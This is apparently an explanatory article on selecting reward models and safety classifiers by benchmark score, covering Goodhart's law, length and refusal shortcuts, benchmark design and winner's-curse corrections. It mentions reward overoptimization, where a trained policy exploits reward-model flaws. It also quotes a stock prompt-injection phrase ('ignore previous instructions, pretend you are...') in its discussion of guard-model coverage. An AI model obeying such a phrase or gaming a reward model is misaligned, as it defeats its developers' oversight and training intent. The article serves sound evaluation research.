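# Choosing reward models and safety classifiers by test score: how the choice can favour the wrong model, and how to prevent it

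## What reward models and safety classifiers are and how they are chosen

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train or steer a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. A safety classifier, also called a guard model, labels a request or a response as harmful or acceptable, and a service can then block anything labelled harmful. Both stand in for human judgement where there is too much text for people to review.

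Developers usually train many candidate reward models or safety classifiers, score each on an evaluation set and keep the top scorer. The score is a measurable proxy for the intended property, which is what developers want the model to do in use, such as rank responses as informed people would. A candidate can score well without having that property, so developers can choose the wrong model even when every score is calculated correctly.

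### Learning from pairs

Training a reward model usually starts with people comparing responses. Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first public test and leaderboard for reward models, describes how labelers see a prompt with several responses and choose among them. This produces a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The labels are opinions given under particular instructions and often in a hurry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

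Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model's probability for the human's choice is $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability and is about 0.20 here. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and the loss falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other.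 Training pushes the gap up with a strength equal to one minus the probability, so it pushes more than four times as hard on a pair in the wrong order (0.82) as on the same pair in the right order (0.18).

The probabilities depend only on the gap between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* when deriving the formula, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers must judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs outside its training data, its calibration (whether its stated probabilities match how often people agree) and what happens when they use it.

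The model is normally an existing language model with a small added layer, called a head, that turns its last internal state into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) starts from a language model with 72 billion parameters. *OR Else* freezes a model with about one billion parameters and trains only a head with about one million, using 8,000 pairs.

The usual test score for a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which it scores the better response above the worse ones. The head in *OR Else* scored 60–61% even on pairs from its own training. Chance accuracy is 50% with two responses per item. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct response against three wrong ones on most items, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%, so a score of 60% there is a much better result. Ranking accuracy also does not reflect margins, so a chosen response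 that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 1.5. *RewardBench 2* scores margins in only one of its six domains, which consists of questions with several equally good answers ("Name a color of the rainbow").

### From scores to behaviour

The policy is the language model that a developer trains or steers with a reward model. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-N, in which the developer draws N responses to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy's parameters. In a worked example from Lambert, four responses to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and best-of-4 returns the one with 0.7. The user gets a better response if the reward model ranks well, but the developer has to generate the other three responses and discard them.

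Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is imperfect and was trained on a limited range of text. A third method, rejection sampling, picks top-scoring responses as in best-of-N and then trains the policy to imitate them.

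### Safety classifiers and their errors

A safety classifier, or guard model, may judge the user's request, the assistant's response, or both. *TRACE* (2026), a test set for guard models, also has them judge the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. The output can be very simple. *Exstill* (2026), which compares several guard models, describes Meta's Llama Guard 4 as outputting only "safe" or "unsafe".

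Four numbers describe the errors. Take an invented test of 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable requests | 60 | 740 | 800 |

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags: 180/200, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable requests that it flags by mistake: 60/800, or 7.5%.
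- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful: 180/240, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 0.82.

Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test, and so does F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports these figures for its companion guard for user requests: a false positive rate of 4.3%, a false negative rate of 9.5%, precision of 91.8% and recall of 90.5%. If these figures come from pooled counts, about 35% of the test items must have been harmful, a proportion that few services see in their traffic.

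Developers mostly rank classifiers by F1. *TRACE* calls it a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements, which seems too generous, because two classifiers can have nearly the same F1 while one flags more than twice as many harmless items. In the *Exstill* comparison, Polyglot-DC2-Guard's F1 for detecting harm is within a point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's, but it flags 9.8% of harmless items, less than half the Qwen model's rate. Llama Guard 4 flags even fewer, 6.8%, but its English F1 is 13 to 15 points lower. These are a developer's own measurements, so they deserve some caution.

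Many classifiers produce a probability, and the developer sets the cut-off above which a request counts as harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures how many of 105 harmful requests one safety classifier catches at different cut-offs. With the cut-off set to give a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chatbot conversations, the classifier caught 24% of the harmful requests. At 5% it caught 62%, and at 10% it caught 68%. A comparison of two classifiers therefore depends on their cut-offs as well as the models, and a badly placed cut-off can make the better model score lower.

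### The usual way of choosing

Training runs differ in their data, base model, random seed (which determines things like the order of the examples), and settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Small changes in any of these produce different models. For language-model training in general, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, searching again in the best region, and then running several seeds on the best few settings.

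Malik and colleagues did something similar for reward models on a large scale, training 120 of them. They varied the number of epochs (one to three), the learning rate (three values), the base model (several) and the training data (a collection of 270,000 preference pairs, another of 80,000, and mixtures of the two). For each combination of base model and data, they reported the top model across settings and seeds. Their purpose was to study the benchmark, and they say that they did not tune it to their own models. But a developer choosing a reward model would follow much the same procedure, scoring many candidates on one fixed evaluation set and picking the one with the highest score.

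Developers also make smaller, easily overlooked decisions by test score. *Nemotron-Cascade* tried longer training schedules for its reward model and settled on a single epoch because it gave the best results. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, considered several rules for combining the classifier's outputs into a verdict and adopted the one with the best average F1. Someone who picks a finished model from a published comparison is also choosing by score, even though they train nothing. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) compares its guard with eight others on seven benchmarks. Its smaller version has an average F1 of 90.9, and the best of the others has 87.0. A buyer who picks the top row of that table is choosing among at least nine candidates.

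If the test measures the intended property at all, the top scorer is usually a better choice than a candidate picked at random. Lambert recommends taking many draws to get the strongest model, but warns that the developer has to balance a model that is actually better against "the benefit of re-rolling from evaluation noise".

### Goodhart's law and two kinds of pressure

The general hazard is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it to guide policy. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

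*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. The most basic requires only that a measure contain some error. If the measure is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal, then choosing the case with the highest $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for favourable noise, so the winner's $G$ will tend to fall short of its $M$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable for any inexact measure. Its size depends on how many candidates compete and how noisy the test is.

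With reward models, this kind of pressure can enter at two separate points, which discussions often confuse. One is when a developer compares finished reward models, for example 120 of them, on one test. The comparison doesn't change the models and only determines which one the developer chooses. Selection pressure is the tendency of a choice made by score to favour whatever raises the score, and it grows with the number of candidates.

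When the developer then trains a policy against the chosen reward model, the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is about this later stage, in which a policy trained too far can gain reward while its true quality stalls or falls. This training exposes a bad choice of reward model. A flaw that affects no test item doesn't lower a candidate's test score, but the policy may well find responses that score highly because of that flaw.

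A precaution against one of these pressures can leave the other unchanged. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot training in production, uses one reward model to guide reinforcement learning and a second to compare the resulting policies. The second helps guard against policies that have learned the quirks of the first, although both were trained from the same language model on the same preference data, so they may share some errors. Using a second reward model does not address how the team chose the two models.

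There are three ways a candidate can win the comparison without having the intended property, and one is luck. Malik and colleagues list two reward models that scored 72.9 and 71.9 despite having the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring one may have a better model or may just have been lucky.

Another is contamination, which occurs when a candidate's training data includes test items or close copies of them. A reward model trained on a test prompt and its chosen response can get that item right from memory. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and suspected "metric capture" of the older test. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would repeatedly tuning models to score well on a public benchmark.

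The remaining way is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer on the test set but not in general. If the better responses in a test set also tend to be longer, a reward model can score well by rewarding length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that selecting responses with such a model may then yield longer answers that are no better.

A candidate that wins on something other than the intended property can be said to have exploited the criterion, but this describes the outcome and does not imply intention. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, for cases where an agent with its own goals works against the person doing the measuring. Selection on a noisy measure requires no such agent. A reward model that wins because it favours long answers need not represent the test, the developer or the fact that anyone is choosing.

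## Stating the property and building the evaluation set

A test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of the test's items. An ordinary collection of prompts and responses may have few such items. So before collecting items, the developer should write down what the model has to do in use and then ask which wrong models would also pass the proposed test.

"Prefers helpful responses" is too vague to guide the choice of test items. For a homework chatbot, a better statement would be that, on questions students actually send, the reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones regardless of length or formatting, and gives similar scores to different correct answers to the same question. Testing this requires real student questions, including some with several right answers, and wrong answers that are longer or better formatted than the right ones. The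 statement doesn't cover refusals, so the developer still has to decide whether they matter.

### A rule that only measures length

In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, the better response is longer in 700, shorter in 250 and equally long in 50. A rule that picks the longer response, and guesses when lengths are equal, gets 700 + 25 = 725 right. We can compare this rule with two candidates that judge content. Candidate A is right 70% of the time whatever the lengths, while candidate B tends to favour longer responses.

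| | Better response longer (700) | Better response shorter (250) | Same length (50) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 100% | 0% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Candidate A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Candidate B | 85% | 44% | 70% | 74.0% |

B has the highest score across all pairs, and A scores lower than even the rule. If the developer instead weights the "longer" and "shorter" columns equally, A scores 70%, B 64.5% and the rule 50%.

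If longer responses really are better in this data, length is legitimate evidence for B to use as long as the reward model only grades responses that someone else has picked. Once the reward model is used to steer a policy, best-of-N or reinforcement learning will favour long responses because they are long, and length will stop being evidence of quality.

The bias can also favour short answers. In the maths part of the original RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions, and an early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback wrote the wrong ones. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407.1 for machine-written solutions with every step explained. A reward model could therefore score higher on that set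 by preferring shorter answers.

Favouring refusals is another shortcut. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, each item has one response that declines the request, at least in part, and three that comply. A reward model that scores refusals higher regardless of the request could do well there.

### Separating style from substance

The most direct defence is to build pairs that differ only in correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why such pairs are hard for reward models to rank correctly. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

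For most of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response. In the chat domain, Liu and colleagues used a special prompt to make it insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. For code and maths they sampled many answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong. They then had GPT-4o produce three versions of each response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). That gives nine comparisons per prompt:

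| | Wrong response concise | Wrong response detailed | Wrong response detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right response concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right response detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right response detailed, with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The length rule from the example above would get nearly all the easy comparisons right, about half the normal ones and almost none of the hard ones, for an average near 50%. This pattern is clearest in the chat domain, where concise responses average 40 tokens and detailed ones over 350. In the code domain the averages are much closer, at about 500 and 625 tokens.

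Liu and colleagues reported that Skywork-Reward, then among the leading reward models, got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. Later reward models do much better on RM-Bench, and developers still use it. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, reports results on both RM-Bench and the original RewardBench. The hard score is worth reading separately, because a model can have a decent average and still fail whenever the wrong answer looks nicer.

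RM-Bench's safety domain also tests for the refusal shortcut by including harmless prompts that sound alarming ("How to kill an enemy in Video Game?"). A model that always prefers the refusal would be right on 284 of the 441 prompts, or 64%.

An evaluation set made only of planted errors may overstate how well a candidate will catch real ones. When Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, they compared wrong answers that language models had produced naturally with wrong answers the models had been asked to produce. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect.

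### Choosing prompts and labels

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and Malik and colleagues made different choices for each:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some planted | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs tested the rule |
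| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply when they should decline | Written rubrics and a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | Manual check of the method, not of each item |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect, alongside several correct answers | Manual check |

About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The team checked its prompts against twenty widely used evaluations to make sure that none overlapped. One reason to use new prompts is that candidates may have trained on old ones. Another is that if a developer tests the reward model and the finished policy on the same questions, the two scores may agree just because the questions are the same.

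Reused prompts take less work, and many come with known answers. Liu and colleagues took their maths problems from an existing benchmark and could check answers automatically. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 new prompts and discarded more than a third. Their maths questions came from ordinary users, so correct answers varied in rounding, units and length, and automatic graders made mistakes. For a developer with a particular product in mind, new prompts from that product's users are probably worth the extra work, because they also match the intended use.

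Labels can come from people, programs or other language models. People can judge things that no program can check, such as tone, but they disagree with each other, which is why Malik and colleagues avoided preference labels. Programs are consistent, but they cover only checkable properties and can reward a terrible response because it obeys a rule such as "each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet". The team dropped rules like that one, and took all four responses to each instruction-following prompt from the same language model so that general quality would vary less.

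Language models can label large sets cheaply. For the factuality items, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group of four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Discarding these items removes some labeling errors, though not the ones both models make. It probably also removes many of the hard cases on which reward models would differ most.

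Labels based on human preference and labels based on correctness can both identify a broken reward model, but they rank the serious candidates noticeably differently. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduces the PPE benchmark, which contains 16,038 pairs labeled by human preference and 2,555 prompts whose answers are verifiably right or wrong. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models on PPE and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part. That figure includes three models the team had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46.

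### How many responses, and from how many models

RewardBench 2 has a chance accuracy of 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. Each item has three wrong responses, so scores are not directly comparable with accuracy on pairs. Suppose a reward model scores the right response above a single wrong one 80% of the time. If its scores for right and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, it will score the right response above all three wrong ones about 61% of the time.

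More responses also make rare failures easier to find. Suppose 2% of wrong responses have a feature that a candidate wrongly rewards. A pair with one wrong response includes that feature 2% of the time, a set with three wrong responses about 6%, and a set with 32 wrong responses about 48%. PPE, described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has 32 responses for each of its verifiable prompts. One of its measures is the true correctness of the response that the reward model scores highest, which is what matters in best-of-N. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found that, for a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt helped more than adding prompts.

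Simply having more responses isn't enough, though. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a maths test, using 14 publicly available reward models. They first measured how badly each reward model misled best-of-N selection, with up to 1,024 responses per problem. Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of the selected responses and $g(x)$ the quality according to the reward model, where $x$ measures how far selection has moved from the policy's ordinary output. Their degree of overoptimization is

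$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ is the value of $x$ at 1,024 responses. A value of 0 means that the reward model's scores followed true quality all the way. Measuring this for one reward model took over 500,000 model runs, so a cheap test that predicts $\gamma$ would be valuable. The table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that each test accounts for, with true quality measured by whether the answers were correct.

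| Right responses | Wrong responses | $r^2$, maths policy | $r^2$, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from the early GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the early GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
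| One human solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row, the design of RewardBench's maths section, predicted almost nothing. Rewriting the human solutions to look like model output helped a little, and varying the source of the wrong responses helped far more. Using three restyled copies of one wrong answer was much worse than using a single wrong one from a randomly chosen model.

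Malik and colleagues found a likely reason why test responses should come from a variety of language models. They had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each group of reward models tended to give higher scores to text from the model family it was built on. A test with responses from only one language model would therefore favour candidates built on that model's family. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

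The row with three styles on both sides is essentially RM-Bench's design. Its weak result seems to conflict with the claim by Liu and colleagues that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with policy performance, but the two teams measured different outcomes, so both findings could be right. Kim and colleagues found that the test that best predicted $\gamma$ wasn't the best predictor of results after reinforcement learning, and they advise against treating $\gamma$ as the goal. Their evidence covers only maths. Comparing 16 designs on the same 14 reward models also leaves the exact order of the best few designs uncertain, but the gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is much too large to dismiss for that reason. A sensible evaluation set would use responses from many models and add style-controlled items as a separate check.

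### Questions with several good answers

Many prompts have more than one good answer, and a test with a single "correct" response can't show whether a reward model scores the others fairly. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests this. Its score combines two conditions: every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

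Take "Name a color of the rainbow", and suppose two reward models give these scores:

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Both models meet the accuracy condition. But Model 1 scores its lowest correct answer only 0.5 above the wrong one, while its scores for correct answers span 2.0, so it fails the margin condition. Model 2 passes, with a gap of 2.2 and a span of 0.3. A policy trained with Model 1 would gain more reward from switching violet to red than from switching brown to violet, and might end up answering "red" every time.

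The overall RewardBench 2 score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties items count as much in total as the 495 Focus items, and each Ties item has nearly five times the weight of a Focus item. Those weights may not suit a particular developer. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had nearly the same average, 66.7 and 66.2. The first scored 62.9 on Factuality and 93.7 on Focus, while the second scored 79.6 on Factuality and 63.2 on Focus. For the homework chatbot, the second may well be the better choice despite its lower average. A developer should set the weights from the written statement of the property before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is too easy to choose weights that favour a preferred model.

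### When definitions of harm differ

The people who build a safety classifier and the people who build its test can mean different things by "harmful". *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested six ready-made guard models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to do what it would normally refuse. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B had an F1 of 0 on all three test sets, meaning it didn't correctly flag a single item.

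Majhi and colleagues call this a mismatch of definitions. Llama Guard 3 sorts content into 14 categories of harm, and prompt injection isn't among them. Prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions, pretend you are...", and it need not mention anything harmful. The classifier was therefore right, by its own definitions, to call such prompts safe. The zero is useful to someone who needs to block prompt injection, since this model won't do it, but it is very little evidence of which model is the better content moderator.

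That explanation is less convincing for one of the three sets, which draws on collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Those contain many plain requests for harmful content, which a content moderator should catch. Two other general guard models, Granite Guardian and WildGuard, had an F1 of about 0.90 on that set, while a detector built specifically for prompt injection had 0.004. According to the paper, the zero isn't a parsing error, but a result like this is a reason to read the raw outputs before accepting any explanation.

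The mix of items in the same set can let a useless model pass. The set has 3,196 malicious prompts and only 100 harmless ones, so a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.985. Meta's PromptGuard scored 0.984 and flagged all 100 harmless prompts. The classifier that the paper favours scored slightly lower, at 0.981, although its published precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 41 of the harmless prompts. Majhi and colleagues warn that F1 isn't enough here. A better evaluation would include many more harmless prompts, including ones that sound dangerous, and report the false positive rate separately.

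Before comparing classifiers, a developer should map each one's categories onto the service's written definition of harm. Items that only some classifiers are meant to cover can go in a separate table, so that a gap in coverage isn't mistaken for poor accuracy.

### Differences that a fixed set can't detect

Even a carefully built set leaves some candidates tied. In 2020 D'Amour and co-authors called this problem underspecification. A training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If two candidates give the same answers on every item in the set, their scores can't help the developer choose between them.

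A larger set of the same kind doesn't solve this. If the better response is longer in every pair, a rule that picks the longer response and a perfect judge of quality both score 100%, whether there are 100 pairs or 100,000. Adding a single pair in which the better response is shorter would give them different scores.

This happens with real reward models. Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies because of something the accuracy score didn't capture.

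A developer can find missing items by running the leading candidates on unlabeled prompts and responses from the intended use, then asking people to label the cases where the candidates disagree. This method misses flaws that all the candidates share. If they all prefer long answers, they will agree with each other and the developer won't see the problem.

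## How much of the winning score comes from the choosing

The winning candidate's score on the evaluation set will usually be too high, even if the set contains no shortcut and no candidate has seen the items before. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

### The best of 100 equal candidates

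Suppose a candidate is right on 80% of all the items that the developer could have collected. On a particular set of 1,000 it will get about 800 right, with some variation depending on which items the set happens to contain. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126, \text{ or } 1.26 \text{ points}$$

A single candidate is about as likely to score too high as too low, so its score is right on average. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently of each other. Their scores differ only by luck, so the top scorer is the luckiest. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1.27 points, the winner will on average score about 3.2 points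 too high, or 83.2%.

| Equal, independent candidates | Winner's average error, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Papers often approximate the middle column by $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ for $K$ candidates, which is too high when $K$ is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the approximation gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the correct value is 1.03.

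### Candidates that fail on the same items

Real candidates don't make their errors independently. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Models from a single automated search over designs, tested on a smaller image collection, agreed on about 97.5% of the images.

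Shared errors move all the scores together. If the set happens to contain many easy items, every candidate benefits and none of them wins because of it. Only the items on which candidates differ can decide the winner. For equally accurate candidates, any two of which differ on a share $d$ of $n$ items, the noise that affects the choice has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, two independent candidates would differ on 32% of items, and the formula gives the same 1.26 points as before. If candidates differ on only 10% of items, the formula gives 0.71 points, and the best of 100 scores 1.8 points too high instead of 3.2. If they differ on 5%, the best scores about 1.3 points too high. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of software that trains and tunes models automatically, likewise concludes that one model's standard error is too large a scale for this error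 when all the candidates face the same test items.

For the same reason, a developer should compare two candidates item by item, using McNemar's test. Suppose reward model A ranks 820 of 1,000 pairs correctly and B ranks 800 correctly. If they differ on 60 pairs, A must be right on 40 of those and B on 20. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any such pair, and a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time. If they differ on 300 pairs, the split is 160 to 140, and one at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. A leads by 2 points in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence that A is the better model.

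The 1% figure holds only if the developer chose A and B before seeing any scores. When A is the best of 100 candidates, a lead like this over another candidate may well be luck. The simplest check is to compare the two again on new items.

### Measured inflation on leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 public leaderboards for language models and the programs built around them. For SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries on that sample. They then measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on all 500 tasks. Their estimate of the inflation is the average of this gap over 5,000 samples, scaled down to the noise level of a 500-task test. Every entry is scored on the same sampled tasks, so the method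 accounts for entries tending to fail the same tasks.

The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the inflation would have been nearly 5 points. The estimate is much lower because most entries are too weak to win by luck and the strong ones tend to fail on the same tasks. It still matters because 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the highest on a test of only 50 tasks.

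Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winners on the other half. On average, the winners' scores on the second half were 2.38 points below their uncorrected scores on the first half and 0.73 points below their corrected ones. The correction accounts only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, so it doesn't remove inflation from contamination or from developers who adapt repeated submissions to the scores they get back.

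### How much of a lead is real

Candidates usually do differ in quality, and then a lead is partly real and partly luck. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation $s$ of 1 point, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation $e$ of 1.26 points. The variances add, so the observed scores have a variance of $1 + 1.6 = 2.6$. Real differences contribute 1 of that 2.6, or 38%. If both parts follow normal distributions, the same share applies to any lead:

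$$\text{expected true lead} = \text{observed lead} \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

So a candidate that scores 1 point higher than another is better by 0.38 points on average. The best of 100 candidates will score about 4.04 points above the average candidate, with 1.55 of those points coming from higher true accuracy and 2.49 from luck. The winner is better than a candidate picked at random, but if the average accuracy is 80%, the developer will report 84.0% for a model whose true accuracy is about 81.6%.

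The developer can estimate $s$ from the variance of the scores minus the noise variance. If 100 scores have a variance of 2.6 and 1.6 of that is noise, the true variance is about 1. When candidates share errors, $d/2n$ replaces $e^2$. If they differ on 10% of 1,000 items, $d/2n$ is 0.5, and the real share of a lead rises to 67%.

*Embedded Agency* calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The formula above is that correction. It shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which candidate ranks first. It matters when the developer decides whether a lead justifies replacing a model already in use, and Hu and Tang derive the threshold for that decision. Suppose new candidates are on average 2 points worse than the current model, $s$ is still 1, and $e$, now the noise in the measured difference, is still 1.26. A new candidate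 then needs a measured lead of more than 3.2 points for its expected true lead to be positive.

Their experiments also show how well such formulas work. Language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small selection set. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 separate items. For the first rewrites that the program adopted, the gain on the selection set exceeded the gain on the separate items as follows:

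| Items in the selection set | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

These averages are close, but the errors in single settings are larger. At 16 items, the formula predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points in one setting, where the actual figure was 12.9, and 5.9 points in another, where it was 1.9. The formula is a good guide to how much luck to expect over many choices, but not a precise correction for a single one. Over whole runs, acceptance rules built on the formula did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

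### Adding a shortcut

So far, all the error has come from which items happened to be in the set, but a shortcut adds a different kind of error. In the invented length example, candidate B's preference for long answers raised its score from 64.5% to 74.0%, and would raise it by about as much on another set with the same mix of lengths.

Suppose candidates differ in how much a shortcut adds to their scores, with a standard deviation $b$ of 2 points, and that this is unrelated to their true accuracy. The real share of a lead becomes

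$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + b^2 + e^2}$$

Only $e^2$ depends on the number of items. With $s = 1$ as before:

| Items | Real share of a lead, no shortcut | Real share of a lead, with shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 20% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

Adding test items reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of shortcuts. With the shortcut, only a fifth of the winner's lead is real, even on a test with unlimited items. The top scorer of 100 candidates on that test would be 1.12 points better than the average candidate, compared with 1.55 points on a 1,000-item test without the shortcut. A 400-item test without the shortcut would do as well as the unlimited test with it.

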